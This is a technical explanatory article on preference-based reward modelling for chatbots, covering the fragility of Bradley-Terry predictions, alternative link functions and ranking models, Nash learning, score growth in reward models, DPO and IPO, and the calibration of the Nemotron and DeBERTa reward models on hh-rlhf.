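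*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) traces the difficulty to a constant, κ, which is 1 divided by the slope of the link function at the widest gap between any two options. κ is four times the maximum amplification factor at that gap. If scores range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Several earlier methods guarantee that regret stays below a bound proportional to κ. Under such a bound, the number of judgements needed to bring the average loss below a given level grows with the square of κ, so the guarantee is almost useless when some answers are far better than others.

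A guarantee can be much too pessimistic, so this does not prove that the methods need so many judgements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the weakness is real, at least for some ways of choosing pairs. Some developers compare an answer from the current chatbot with one from the original chatbot. As training proceeds, the current chatbot wins almost every time, even when its answer is still far from the best available, and the judgements no longer show how to improve the chatbot.

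Li and Yan (2025) proved this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for a case much like the example of i, j and k. There are two good answers, one of them 2 points better than the other, and a bad answer far below both. The learner always compares its current choice with an answer from a fixed reference model, which nearly always gives the bad one. If the bad answer is 10 points below the best, the learner can remain measurably short of the best policy for about 11,000 rounds. People comparing the two good answers directly would choose the better one 88% of the time, so a few dozen such comparisons would normally be enough to identify it. The proof guarantees this failure in only 1 run out of 64, though it may well be more common.

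Drawing both answers from the current chatbot is not always safe either. In Li and Yan's other example, a learner that does this can keep comparing two inferior answers without trying the best one. They put the chance of this at 16% or more, and it can again last for an exponentially long time. Each judgement is informative about the gap between the two inferior answers, but the learner needs to know how they compare with the best one.

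Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by replacing the opponent as the chatbot improves. They train the chatbot for a while against a fixed opponent, make the result the next opponent, and repeat this about as many times as there are points in the range of scores. Each stage only has to improve modestly on the last. Once an answer leads its opponent by no more than 1 point, the points it loses relative to the best answer are at most 20 times the range multiplied by the loss in its probability of winning, so the factor grows in proportion to the range instead of exponentially.

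The total number of judgements in their guarantee grows with the seventh power of the range. For very wide ranges, this is much slower than exponential growth, but at 10 points the seventh power is ten million, before counting the other terms. The main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features, though an appendix extends the result. Li and Yan's own method compares answers from successive versions of the chatbot. They prove a guarantee that is polynomial in every parameter, but only for a fixed list of answers without prompts.

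Ben Yahmed and colleagues allow much more general scoring functions. Their method picks both answers at once, favouring pairs that look good and whose score difference is still uncertain. The main term of their regret bound depends on the link function's slope near the best answers, where it is steep, and κ appears only in a term that matters less as judgements accumulate. They conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from exact scores. This holds in the long run, but a large κ can still lead to high regret early on.

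*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another line of work that avoids the exponential, in which the learner minimises preference regret. This measures the loss in an answer's probability of beating an opponent, rather than the loss in points. The log-odds objection then applies in reverse, because an answer that beats a weak opponent 99% of the time has almost no preference regret, even if it scores several points below the best answer.

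The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human raters. On new prompts of the same kind, their method had a win rate of 73.3%, against 72.4% for ordinary repeated DPO and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. These differences are too small to demonstrate an exponential saving.

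In a separate and more telling test in the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained one chatbot on pairs of its own current answers and another on pairs that each included an answer from the original chatbot. After three rounds, the two beat the original 91% and 89% of the time, which makes them look nearly equal, but their average scores from the reward model differed by 2.6 points. (The paper's table lists the higher average for the chatbot with the 89% win rate, but the discussion and the main results suggest that the two averages were swapped.) The original chatbot corresponds to k here, and comparing both chatbots with it hides most of the difference between them.

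These methods all aim to find the best answers, so they can stop asking about bad ones. A developer who needs to know how far i is above k does not always need exponentially many comparisons either. Bong and Rinaldo's bound on the error depends on the gaps between options that raters actually compare, not on the whole range of scores. To measure a lead of 9.2 points with a standard error of 0.2, raters would have to compare i with k directly about 250,000 times. If nine other answers were evenly spaced between them, about 12,000 comparisons of neighbours in total would be enough. This requires answers of intermediate quality and relies on people's choices following the chain rule along all ten steps.

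## Do other preference models escape the problem?

The figures so far mostly come from the logistic curve, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the link function.

### Other link functions

The main alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is the one psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927, which uses a normal curve. Thurstone assumed that the impression an option makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose whichever option makes the better impression at the time. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) names Thurstone's models and Bradley-Terry models as the most common ones for comparisons. Yellott (1977) explains that Thurstone's theory yields the Bradley-Terry model if the differences between impressions follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal one.

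The amplification factor is again a ratio of two slopes. For all three curves below, it is largest when i and j have equal scores. The table gives this maximum, followed by each curve's predictions in Xu and Kankanhalli's example, where k beats j with probability 0.02. The Cauchy curve is an extreme case because it approaches 0 and 1 very slowly.

| Link function | Largest factor at p_ik = 0.99 | Largest factor at p_ik = 0.999 | Prediction for i over j if p_ik = 0.9801 | if p_ik = 0.99 | if p_ik = 0.9999 |
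|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone) | 15 | 118 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 25 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Cauchy | 1,014 | 101,000 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

The normal curve is somewhat less fragile because its tails are thin, so raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 takes a smaller gain in score. On the Cauchy curve, the same increase takes a much larger gain, which moves the predicted probability that i is preferred to j from one half to nearly 1.

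In *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, Latta (1979) ordered such models by how they combine two preference probabilities to predict a third, and found that curves with short tails tend to give more extreme predictions than curves with long ones. If i beats k and k beats j, each with probability 0.9, the normal curve gives 0.995 for i over j, the logistic 0.988 and the Cauchy 0.949. When two strong preferences point in opposite directions, the short-tailed curve instead gives the prediction closest to 0.5.

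Thurstone's curve also reduces the number of judgements needed. If i and j each beat k with probability 0.99, matching 100 direct comparisons takes about 1,800 judgements per side, compared with 5,050 with the logistic curve. But this saving depends on the normal curve being accurate in the tails, which is hard to check. With suitable scaling, the normal and logistic curves never differ by as much as 0.01, so a developer would need many judgements to tell them apart. Near certainty, though, a difference of 0.01 is enough to change the prediction for another pair.

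Fang and colleagues describe a property that all these models share, called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats k at least half the time and k beats j at least half the time, then the probability that i beats j is at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. When i beats k with probability 0.99 and j beats k with probability 0.98, this property implies only that i beats j with probability between 0.50 and 0.99. The two preferences determine which answer is better, but whether the prediction is 0.61, 0.67 or 0.98 depends on the choice of curve.

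Using a different link function that meets Xu and Kankanhalli's conditions can change where the amplification occurs but can't remove it. If p_kj is fixed and p_ik rises from 0 to 1, the predicted p_ij also rises from 0 to 1, so the amplification factor must average 1. If the factor never exceeded 1, it would have to equal 1 everywhere, and p_ij would always equal p_ik, regardless of what people thought of k and j. The factor must therefore exceed 1 somewhere.

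The underlying cause is that these models map probabilities, which have limits, onto scores, which have none. A straight-line link function avoids this by keeping all the scores within half a point of each other:

p_ij = 1/2 + s_i − s_j

A model with the chain rule p_ij = p_ik + p_kj − 1/2 always has an amplification factor of 1. But if i beats k with probability 0.9 and k beats j with probability 0.8, the rule gives p_ij = 1.2, which is not a probability. The model is stable because it cannot represent several strong preferences in a row, which are common when answers range from very good to very bad.

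### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model predicts how people will rank several options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, where people pick the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(score). Fang and colleagues trace the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are present.

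Take the example in which the odds are 99 to 1 for i over k and 49 to 1 for j over k. The three options then have weights of 99, 49 and 1, and the probability that people rank i first, j second and k last is

p_ijk = 99/149 × 49/50 ≈ 0.65

Xu and Kankanhalli ask whether such ranking probabilities are as sensitive as pairwise ones. For that they need a counterpart to the chain rule, which they call Lemma 5. It compares rankings that differ only in the order of the last two options. If people have already put k first, all that remains is a choice between i and j, so p_kij / p_kji equals the odds of i over j. Replacing every score difference in the formula with a ratio of this kind gives, for three options,

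p_ijk = 1 / (1 + p_kji/p_kij + p_jki/p_jik) × 1 / (1 + p_ikj/p_ijk)

They then change one ranking probability, such as p_kij, hold the others fixed, and measure how fast p_ijk changes. As with pairs, they draw a square, with p_kij along one side and p_kji along the other, and calculate the area in which the factor exceeds M. Their Proposition 2 gives

area = β² / (6αM²)

In this case α is 1 plus the odds of k over i, and β is the probability that people put j above k. The expressions are longer for other rankings, but α is never below 1 and β is always below 1, so the sensitive area for rankings is less than 1/(6M²), while the area for pairs is more than 1/(5M²). These bounds prove Theorem 2, that for any M above 1 the sensitive area is larger for pairs than for rankings of three or more options. With M = 10, it is about 0.0032 for pairs and at most 0.0017 for rankings.

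Adding options to the ranking raises α and lowers β, which shrinks the area further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that models of longer rankings are more robust, though the data cost more to collect.

### What the two areas measure

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The reasons follow from the model's definition, and Xu and Kankanhalli do not discuss them.

The areas for pairs and rankings are not directly comparable because they are measured in different squares. For pairs, p_ik and p_kj can vary independently, so the whole square is possible. For rankings, k–i–j and k–j–i are outcomes of the same task, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and only half of the square is possible. As a share of that half, the limit for rankings doubles to 0.0033 at M = 10, which is no longer below the figure for pairs.

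Ranking probabilities are also small, and they shrink as rankings get longer. Five options have 120 possible rankings, with an average probability of 0.008. The sensitive region lies in the corner where both ranking probabilities are close to 0, so it can contain a large share of realistic cases even though its area is small. In the example, k–i–j has a probability of 0.0045 and k–j–i a probability of 0.0022. At these values, p_ijk changes 48 times as fast as p_kij, compared with 22 times for pairs with the same scores.

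The probability of any one ranking also shrinks as rankings get longer. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so the probability of a particular ranking usually changes little in absolute terms, however unstable the scores are. This explains part of the extra robustness that Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to longer rankings.

More fundamentally, Proposition 2 describes a change that cannot happen within the model. With three options, two score gaps determine all six ranking probabilities. The calculation changes the gap between i and j while holding the i-k and j-k gaps fixed, even though the first gap is the difference between the other two. The formula for three options also has p_ijk on both sides. Applying the paper's derivative to that term gives a factor of 0.02 for the effect of p_ijk on itself, which should be 1.

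Developers usually want to use the scores to predict which of two answers will be preferred. In a Plackett-Luce model, the probability that i is preferred to j is the sum of the probabilities of the three rankings that put i above j. In the example this sum is 99/148, or 0.67, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model follows from Plackett-Luce in this way. Pairwise predictions therefore follow the same chain rule whether the scores came from pairs or from rankings, and the amplification factor is still 22.

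### Why rankings can still help

Longer rankings can still make predictions steadier, mainly because someone who ranks i, j and k has compared i with j directly. This explanation is not in Xu and Kankanhalli's paper, but the information in each judgement supports it.

Suppose again that i and j are equally good and each beats k with probability 0.99. One direct comparison of i and j carries 0.25 units of information about the gap between them, and one ranking of all three carries 0.2525. The ranking gives as much information about the gap as about 100 separate comparisons with k, and 99% of that information comes from how it orders i and j.

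If the rankings never include i and j together, most of the benefit disappears. Suppose some people rank i with two equally bad answers, and others rank j with the same two. Each ranking gives about twice as much information about i's or j's lead as a single comparison with k, because either bad answer might beat the good one. It would still take about 50 such rankings to match one direct comparison of i and j. The benefit depends on which answers appear together, and longer rankings help only by including more of them together.

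*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the different types of people behind the data requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise choices alone cannot do it. Suppose half the raters rank i, j, k and the other half rank k, j, i. If each rater judges only one pair, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the two groups. The paper presents this as a problem of disagreement between people, so the benefit is separate from that of a smaller amplification factor.

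### Dropping the single scale

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both give each option one score, which implies the chain rule. The alternative is to estimate the preference probability for each pair without requiring it to agree with any other pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network that takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The paper suggests starting from a language model that already answers "which do you prefer?" and training it on human choices.

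Such a model can represent cyclic preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that these can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank i over j over k, another third rank j over k over i, and the rest rank k over i over j, then two thirds prefer i to j, two thirds prefer j to k, and two thirds prefer k to i.

A model without a single scale is also less affected by which pairs are compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when people's choices do not fit a Bradley-Terry model, training one finds the closest fit, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose people choose i over k with probability 0.99 and j over k with probability 0.98, but i over j with probability only 0.40. With no direct comparisons of i and j, the fitted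 model predicts 0.67 for that pair. With one direct comparison for every hundred of each other pair, it predicts 0.60. With equal numbers of all three, it predicts 0.41, even though people's preferences are the same in each case. A model that estimates each pair separately would approach 0.40 given enough direct comparisons, regardless of how often the other pairs are compared.

However, the single scale sometimes fits well. Pukdee and colleagues also show that if a developer draws the chosen answers from one source and the rejected answers independently from another, the resulting data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

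A model without scores has no highest-scoring answer, so developers need another way to decide what the chatbot should produce. Munos and colleagues set up a game in which two players each choose a chatbot, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their chatbot's answer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching chatbots. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, people prefer the equilibrium chatbot's answers to those of any other chatbot at least half the time.

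Munos and colleagues argue that this solution is less sensitive to small changes in who the raters are. In their example, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle among three answers. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores the first answer highest, and a chatbot trained to maximize that score always gives that answer. If the group is slightly larger, the chatbot always gives the second answer. The Nash chatbot gives each answer roughly a third of the time in both cases, and these shares change smoothly with the group's size.

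The equilibrium does not always change smoothly with preferences. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium without a penalty picks only that answer, so it too can switch abruptly when a preference crosses one half. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium must mix answers only when there is no such winner.

With the penalty, the Nash approach has a more dependable advantage. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the formula for the equilibrium, which up to a constant is

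log-probability of an answer = its original log-probability + (its chance of beating the equilibrium chatbot) / β

Ordinary RLHF uses an answer's score in place of its chance of winning. Raising p_ik from 0.98 to 0.99 raises i's score by 0.70 points if k's score stays fixed. The same change directly raises i's chance of winning by at most 0.01, and by almost nothing if the chatbot seldom produces k. These numbers are not directly comparable because the two formulas use β on different scales, but only the chance of winning has an upper limit.

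Horwitz and colleagues object that the game is based only on the average chance of winning, so an answer that some people love and others hate can look the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in the overall win rate.

### What happens to pairs that nobody compared

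Dropping the scale removes the forced prediction, but also the shortcut that made scores attractive. In a table with one probability per pair, the entry for i and j is blank if nobody has compared them. A network like that of Munos and colleagues accepts any two answers as input, so it will still produce a probability, but that probability is not guaranteed to be steady or correct. No model can extract information about i and j that the judgements against k do not contain. Munos and colleagues tested their method by judging the summaries it produced, which does not show whether its predictions for unseen pairs are steadier.

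As a compromise, some recent models describe each answer with several numbers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a general preference model that treats these numbers as an arrow of fixed length and calculates a score for each pair of arrows. In the simplest version, the arrows point to places on a circle, and the score of answer i against answer j is a scale factor times the sine of the angle between their arrows. Three answers evenly spaced around the circle form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of people's preferences that fits an ordering from the part that forms cycles. The chain rule still applies to the first part if a single score describes it.

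These models can be at least as fragile as Bradley-Terry, as the circle shows. Suppose the scale factor is 5 and the logistic curve turns scores into probabilities. A preference of 0.99 for i over k and a preference of 0.98 for j over k each fit two angles, because the sine has the same value on either side of its peak. Four arrangements therefore match both preferences exactly, and they predict 0.79, 0.99, 0.21 and 0.01 for i over j. In the arrangement that gives 0.79, the amplification factor for a change in p_ik is 40, nearly twice the Bradley-Terry figure. This factor grows without limit as the angle between i and k approaches a right angle, where the sine is flat.

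A network that computes the arrows from the text of the answers cannot place them arbitrarily, so similar answers should usually get arrows that are close together. This may rule out the worst of these predictions in practice, but the constraint comes from the network and its training data, not from the preference model itself.

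## Where do near-certain preferences come from, and how common are they?

A prediction can be very fragile only if the model has learned some near-certain preferences. Sometimes these reflect real agreement. For example, almost nobody prefers an answer in the wrong language. But a reward model can also become near-certain about pairs of answers that people disagree about, because its training data seldom record the disagreement and its training favours ever larger score gaps.

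### One judgement per pair

When each pair of answers is judged only once, every recorded preference is 1 or 0, even if 70% of people prefer answer i to answer k and the true value is 0.7.

Collecting more judgements does not help if the developer merges them. For the dataset behind HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs, on a scale that ran from "slightly better" to "much better" for either answer and had no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where those three judgements were too far apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero.

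Together these rules remove every pair on which the three judgements favour different answers. Two judgements of "slightly better" for one answer and one for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and any wider split exceeds the permitted spread. The rules removed about three pairs in ten, including all those whose judgements had revealed a close preference. Wang and colleagues sensibly wanted to avoid training on labels they could not trust, but the remaining 7,118 pairs make people look more unanimous than they were.

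A network can still learn the missing 0.7 from other pairs. Imagine 1,000 similar pairs, each judged once, with 700 judgements favouring the more detailed answer. If the network can use only the level of detail, the best fit is a probability of 0.7 for every pair, or a gap of 0.85 points. If it can also tell the pairs apart well enough to fit each label separately, the best fit is certainty about all 1,000 labels, including the 300 that record the minority view.

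### Why the scores keep spreading out

The loss, or training penalty, for a pair falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5 points and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps widening an undefeated answer's lead, and it can also spread all of a network's scores apart. When the network ranks every training pair in the recorded order, doubling all its scores lowers every loss, so the scores keep spreading, more and more slowly, until training stops.

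When a network ranks some training pairs wrongly, those errors limit the size of its score gaps, because larger gaps increase the loss on those pairs. In the simplest case, where all the gaps are the same size, the best size is the log-odds of ranking a training pair correctly. That is 2.9 points for a network that gets 95% of the pairs right, 4.6 points at 99% and 6.9 points at 99.9%. The size of the gaps therefore depends on how well the network reproduces its labels, which matches how much people agree only if the network cannot memorize individual judgements.

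The loss also doesn't account for how much better the chosen answer is, a limitation that *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes. The network learns a smaller score gap for a barely better answer than for a vastly better one only to the extent that its other training pairs keep that gap small.

### How the growth looks inside a network

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth to one part of the network. The language model represents a prompt and answer as a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and the final layer turns this into a score. If you picture the hidden state and the layer's weights as two arrows, the score is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

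The length of the weights stayed at about 1 throughout training. The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth is the main source of over-optimization, where a reward model improves on data like its training data but stagnates or gets worse on other data.

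To test this, Hong and colleagues needed to know the true preferences, so they replaced human raters with another reward model, ArmoRM, and treated its scores as correct. For each of 51,200 prompts, ArmoRM labelled one pair of answers drawn from 17 chatbots. Hong and colleagues trained four networks of 1 to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then tested them on further answers from the same chatbots and from four new ones, using both the training prompts and new prompts.

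With the usual loss, a 3-billion-parameter network put about 85% of pairs in ArmoRM's order when only the prompts were new, and about 79% when the chatbots were new as well. Hong and colleagues then compared the usual loss with four alternatives, across the four networks and four test sets:

| Change to the loss | Result in 16 comparisons with the usual loss |
|---|---|
| Push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately, as well as widening the gap | Worse in all 16 |
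| Divide the gap by the size of the two scores, which caps the probability at 0.80 | Worse in all 16, and the worst of the five losses each time |
| Stop pushing once the gap reaches a set size | Better in 5 |
| Penalize batches of scores that stray from zero | Better in 15 |

The first result fits their explanation, since encouraging larger scores made the networks less accurate. The second shows that simply removing the size of the scores also does harm. The fourth loss, which Hong and colleagues proposed themselves, gave consistent but small gains, raising the share of correctly ordered pairs by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

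It is less clear how their penalty works, because the definition and the gradient they give don't match. They define the penalty as the square of the average score in a batch, and add a small multiple of it to the usual loss. Scores of +10 and −10 for a pair would then add no penalty, because they cancel, while raising every score by 100 would be heavily penalized even though it changes no prediction. But the gradient they give is for the average of the squared scores, which would penalize +10 and −10 heavily. Only this second version directly limits the gaps between scores. Whichever they used, the lengths of the hidden states varied less with the penalty than without it.

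Hong and colleagues also trained networks with 8 billion parameters on a stronger dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences. They compared these networks with one that other developers had trained on the same data without the penalty. The network with the strongest penalty was more accurate on the hard pairs (55.7%, compared with 47.8% without the penalty) but less accurate on the easy pairs (81.9%, compared with 88.4%). Overall accuracy was the same, at about 70%. Very large gaps on easy pairs may therefore reduce accuracy on close ones.

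None of these tests measured preference probabilities. ArmoRM always ranks a given pair the same way, so every true preference in the main experiment was 0 or 1, and a large score gap was correct whenever the order was correct. The study shows how training spreads scores out, but it cannot show how far the resulting probabilities differ from those of people who disagree with each other.

### How answers are linked when no pair shares one

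Each prompt in Hong and colleagues' training data has one pair of answers, so no answer k was ever compared with both i and j. This is common in such datasets, where the network links answers through its shared parameters.

For the final layer, one can write down how a judgement about one pair affects another. A training step on a judgement that i is better than k changes the gap between any two answers a and b by

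step size × (probability the model gave to k) × (h_i − h_k)·(h_a − h_b)

where h is an answer's hidden state and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The effect is large when a differs from b in the same way as i differs from k. If i is politer than k, for example, the step tends to raise the score of every polite answer.

The formula suggests that the amplification factor overstates the danger for some pairs, because the factor assumes that p_kj stays the same when p_ik changes. If i and j are two good answers with nearly the same hidden state, a step that raises i's score raises j's by nearly as much, and the gap between them hardly changes. If i and j are good for different reasons, the step can change one score without changing the other.

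Answers may differ in only a few ways. Hong and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. For the 8-billion-parameter network without the penalty, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on new data. Training on tens of thousands of judgements therefore relied on a few dozen shared features, and new answers differed in ways that had mattered little in training.

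### Why certain labels are a problem for DPO

In DPO, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it than the original chatbot was, so large score gaps require large changes in the chatbot. In 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if answer i always beats answer k in the data, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The chatbot's probability of producing k then falls to zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot no longer limits how far it changes.

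A preference of 0.99 corresponds to a finite gap of 4.6 points, but with β at 0.1, the value Xu and Kankanhalli used in their DPO experiments, the chatbot's odds of producing i instead of k would have to rise by a factor of about 10²⁰. Ordinary RLHF has the same ideal solution for the same scores, but Azar and colleagues argued that a separate reward model usually underfits its labels, which keeps the gaps smaller and leaves the penalty some influence.

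Their alternative, IPO, gives training a finite target. It minimizes

(ln(ratio for the chosen answer) − ln(ratio for the rejected answer) − 1/(2β))²

where each ratio is the new probability of an answer divided by its original probability. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds should rise by a factor of about 150 and no further. If people disagree about a pair and the data contain enough judgements of it, the opposing pulls balance where

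p_ik = 1/2 + s_i − s_k

with the scores defined as in DPO. This is the straight-line link function described earlier, so IPO has the same strength and weakness.

A finite target has not solved the wider problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found over-optimization with both IPO and DPO, although IPO seemed less prone to it. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the loss that stops pushing once the gap reaches a set size had similarly mixed results.

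### How common near-certain preferences are in two reward models

Xu and Kankanhalli counted near-certain preferences in hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two answers in a conversation. They scored its 8,552 test pairs with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model that Wang and colleagues had trained at Nvidia, and with an older, much smaller reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. They then used the logistic curve to turn each pair's score gap into a probability for the answer the rater had chosen.

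| Probability for the answer the rater chose | Nemotron | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,184 (14%) | 22 (0.3%) |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 363 (4%) | 62 (0.7%) |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 3,636 (43%) | 7,037 (82%) |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,574 (18%) | 1,264 (15%) |
| 0.99 or above | 1,795 (21%) | 167 (2%) |

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that strong preferences are not uncommon. That is true of the Nemotron model, which assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the rater's choice in a fifth of the pairs, and above 0.95 to the rejected answer in another seventh. But the DeBERTa model reached 0.99 only a tenth as often on the same answers. The raters' choices were also the same, so the difference must come from the models. Because the dataset has only one label per pair, it cannot show how often people agree 99 times in 100.

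The counts are also little help in estimating how many predictions are fragile, because none of these pairs forms a chain with another. They do show that near-certain preferences, one ingredient of fragility, are common in at least one widely used model.

Xu and Kankanhalli attribute the pile-up of probabilities near 0 and 1 to the variance of the scores, as in the earlier bell-curve example, where the probabilities formed two peaks once the variance exceeded 1. Large gaps between scores are rarer than small ones, but the logistic curve compresses a wide range of large gaps into the last few percentage points at either end. Above that threshold, the compression more than offsets the rarity of large gaps.

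Fitting a bell curve to the table's share of pairs outside the range from 0.10 to 0.90 gives an estimated variance of about 7.7 for the Nemotron model and 1.3 for the DeBERTa model. Both are above the threshold, but the DeBERTa model is only just above it. The bell curve is a rough fit, particularly for the DeBERTa model. It implies that only 0.5% of that model's preferences should be above 0.99 or below 0.01, but the table contains at least four times as many.

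### Whether the Nemotron scores are probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Among pairs where it gives one answer a probability of 0.9, people should choose that answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the models disagreed with the raters, which is a partial check on calibration.

The Nemotron model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.90 in 4,916 pairs, and in 31% of these the rater had chosen the other answer. For a calibrated model, this figure would be at most 10%. The mismatch is worse for probabilities above 0.95, where the rater disagreed in between 26% and 40% of pairs (the table's categories are too coarse to be more exact), compared with at most 5% for a calibrated model. When the DeBERTa model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.90, the rater had chosen the other in only 6% of pairs, which is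 compatible with good calibration.

Such a mismatch is unsurprising given how Nvidia trained the Nemotron model. Wang and colleagues began with a model that predicted helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They then trained it on their filtered comparisons with the usual loss multiplied by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". Suppose 70% of people find i slightly better than k and 30% find k much better. The weights are then 0.7 for i and 0.9 for k, so the best-fitting probability for i is 0.44, even though 70% of people would choose i.

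Finally, they took the change in the network's weights between the helpfulness model and the comparison model and moved further in the same direction. They tried a range of factors and kept the one that worked best, 1.52. Their benchmark, RewardBench, counts how often a model scores the better answer higher, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result. Nothing in this procedure ties the size of a score gap to how often one answer is preferred over the other.

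Wang and colleagues call Bradley-Terry reward models uncalibrated in a different sense, meaning that the scores have no fixed range. Their final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, compared with roughly 0 to 4 for a helpfulness model. A Bradley-Terry model's scores would have no fixed range even if it predicted people's choices perfectly.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the hh-rlhf raters. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on hh-rlhf did poorly on benchmarks, which the researchers attributed to noisy labels. Nvidia's raters also had different instructions, and the DeBERTa model probably learned from hh-rlhf itself, which would give it an advantage. So the Nemotron model may often have picked the better answer when it contradicted a rater, but its 0.99 still doesn't mean a 99% chance that such a rater would agree.

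Matching the model's strong preferences to the raters' choices on average would require dividing all its score gaps by at least 2.8. A preference of 0.99 would then become 0.84 or less, and the maximum amplification factor would fall from 25 to about 1.8. On this dataset, much of the near-certainty therefore comes from the scale of the model's scores rather than from near-unanimous raters. The raw probabilities are still as sensitive as the formula implies, which matters to a developer who uses them without rescaling.

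### Calibration in newer reward models

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, extended calibration from pairs to whole rankings and applied it to reward models. They found that better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate on a benchmark, but not always, so a developer cannot infer good calibration from a high accuracy score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the accuracy and calibration of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. The results depended most on the size of the network and the model from which training started, and less on the method for estimating uncertainty.

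*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still describes the scores of ordinary reward models as relative and uncalibrated, and gives this as a reason to predict a probability for each of several quality ratings instead of a single score. This description does not show that all recent models are as far off as the Nemotron model was on hh-rlhf.

A good calibration result would not show that a model's individual predictions are accurate, and the chain rule uses those individual predictions. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups pairs by the predicted probability that people choose a given answer, compares each group's average prediction with how often people chose that answer, and averages the differences. Thies and colleagues show that errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 0.70 for every pair in a group, while the true probability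 is 0.95 for half of them and 0.45 for the rest. The group's average prediction is exactly right even though every individual prediction is wrong.

The measure is also least sensitive where accuracy matters most for predictions about other pairs. Even if a model gives 0.999 for every pair when the truth is 0.99, the expected calibration error rises by less than 0.01. But each score gap is then 2.3 points too large, enough to move the prediction for two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.91.

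## Has the effect been found in trained models?

A chatbot trained on comparisons may not follow the Bradley-Terry model when it answers questions, so Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the effect appears in trained models, with one experiment on chatbots and another on the Nemotron reward model. They also suggested that their findings apply to leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes. Other researchers have since examined these leaderboards for a related weakness.

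### Dogs, cats and birds

In the first experiment, chatbots learned from made-up preferences about three animals. Each training example paired a question, such as whether one would rather have a dog or a cat, with a chosen answer that favoured one animal and a rejected answer that favoured the other. Xu and Kankanhalli wrote 20 versions of the question and 30 of the answer.

In one version of the data, dogs beat cats in 99% of the examples that compared them. The researchers varied how often cats beat birds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 percentage points. No example compared dogs with birds, so the chatbot had to infer that preference from the comparisons with cats. The researchers also swapped the animals' roles, in case a chatbot's outputs already favored one animal.

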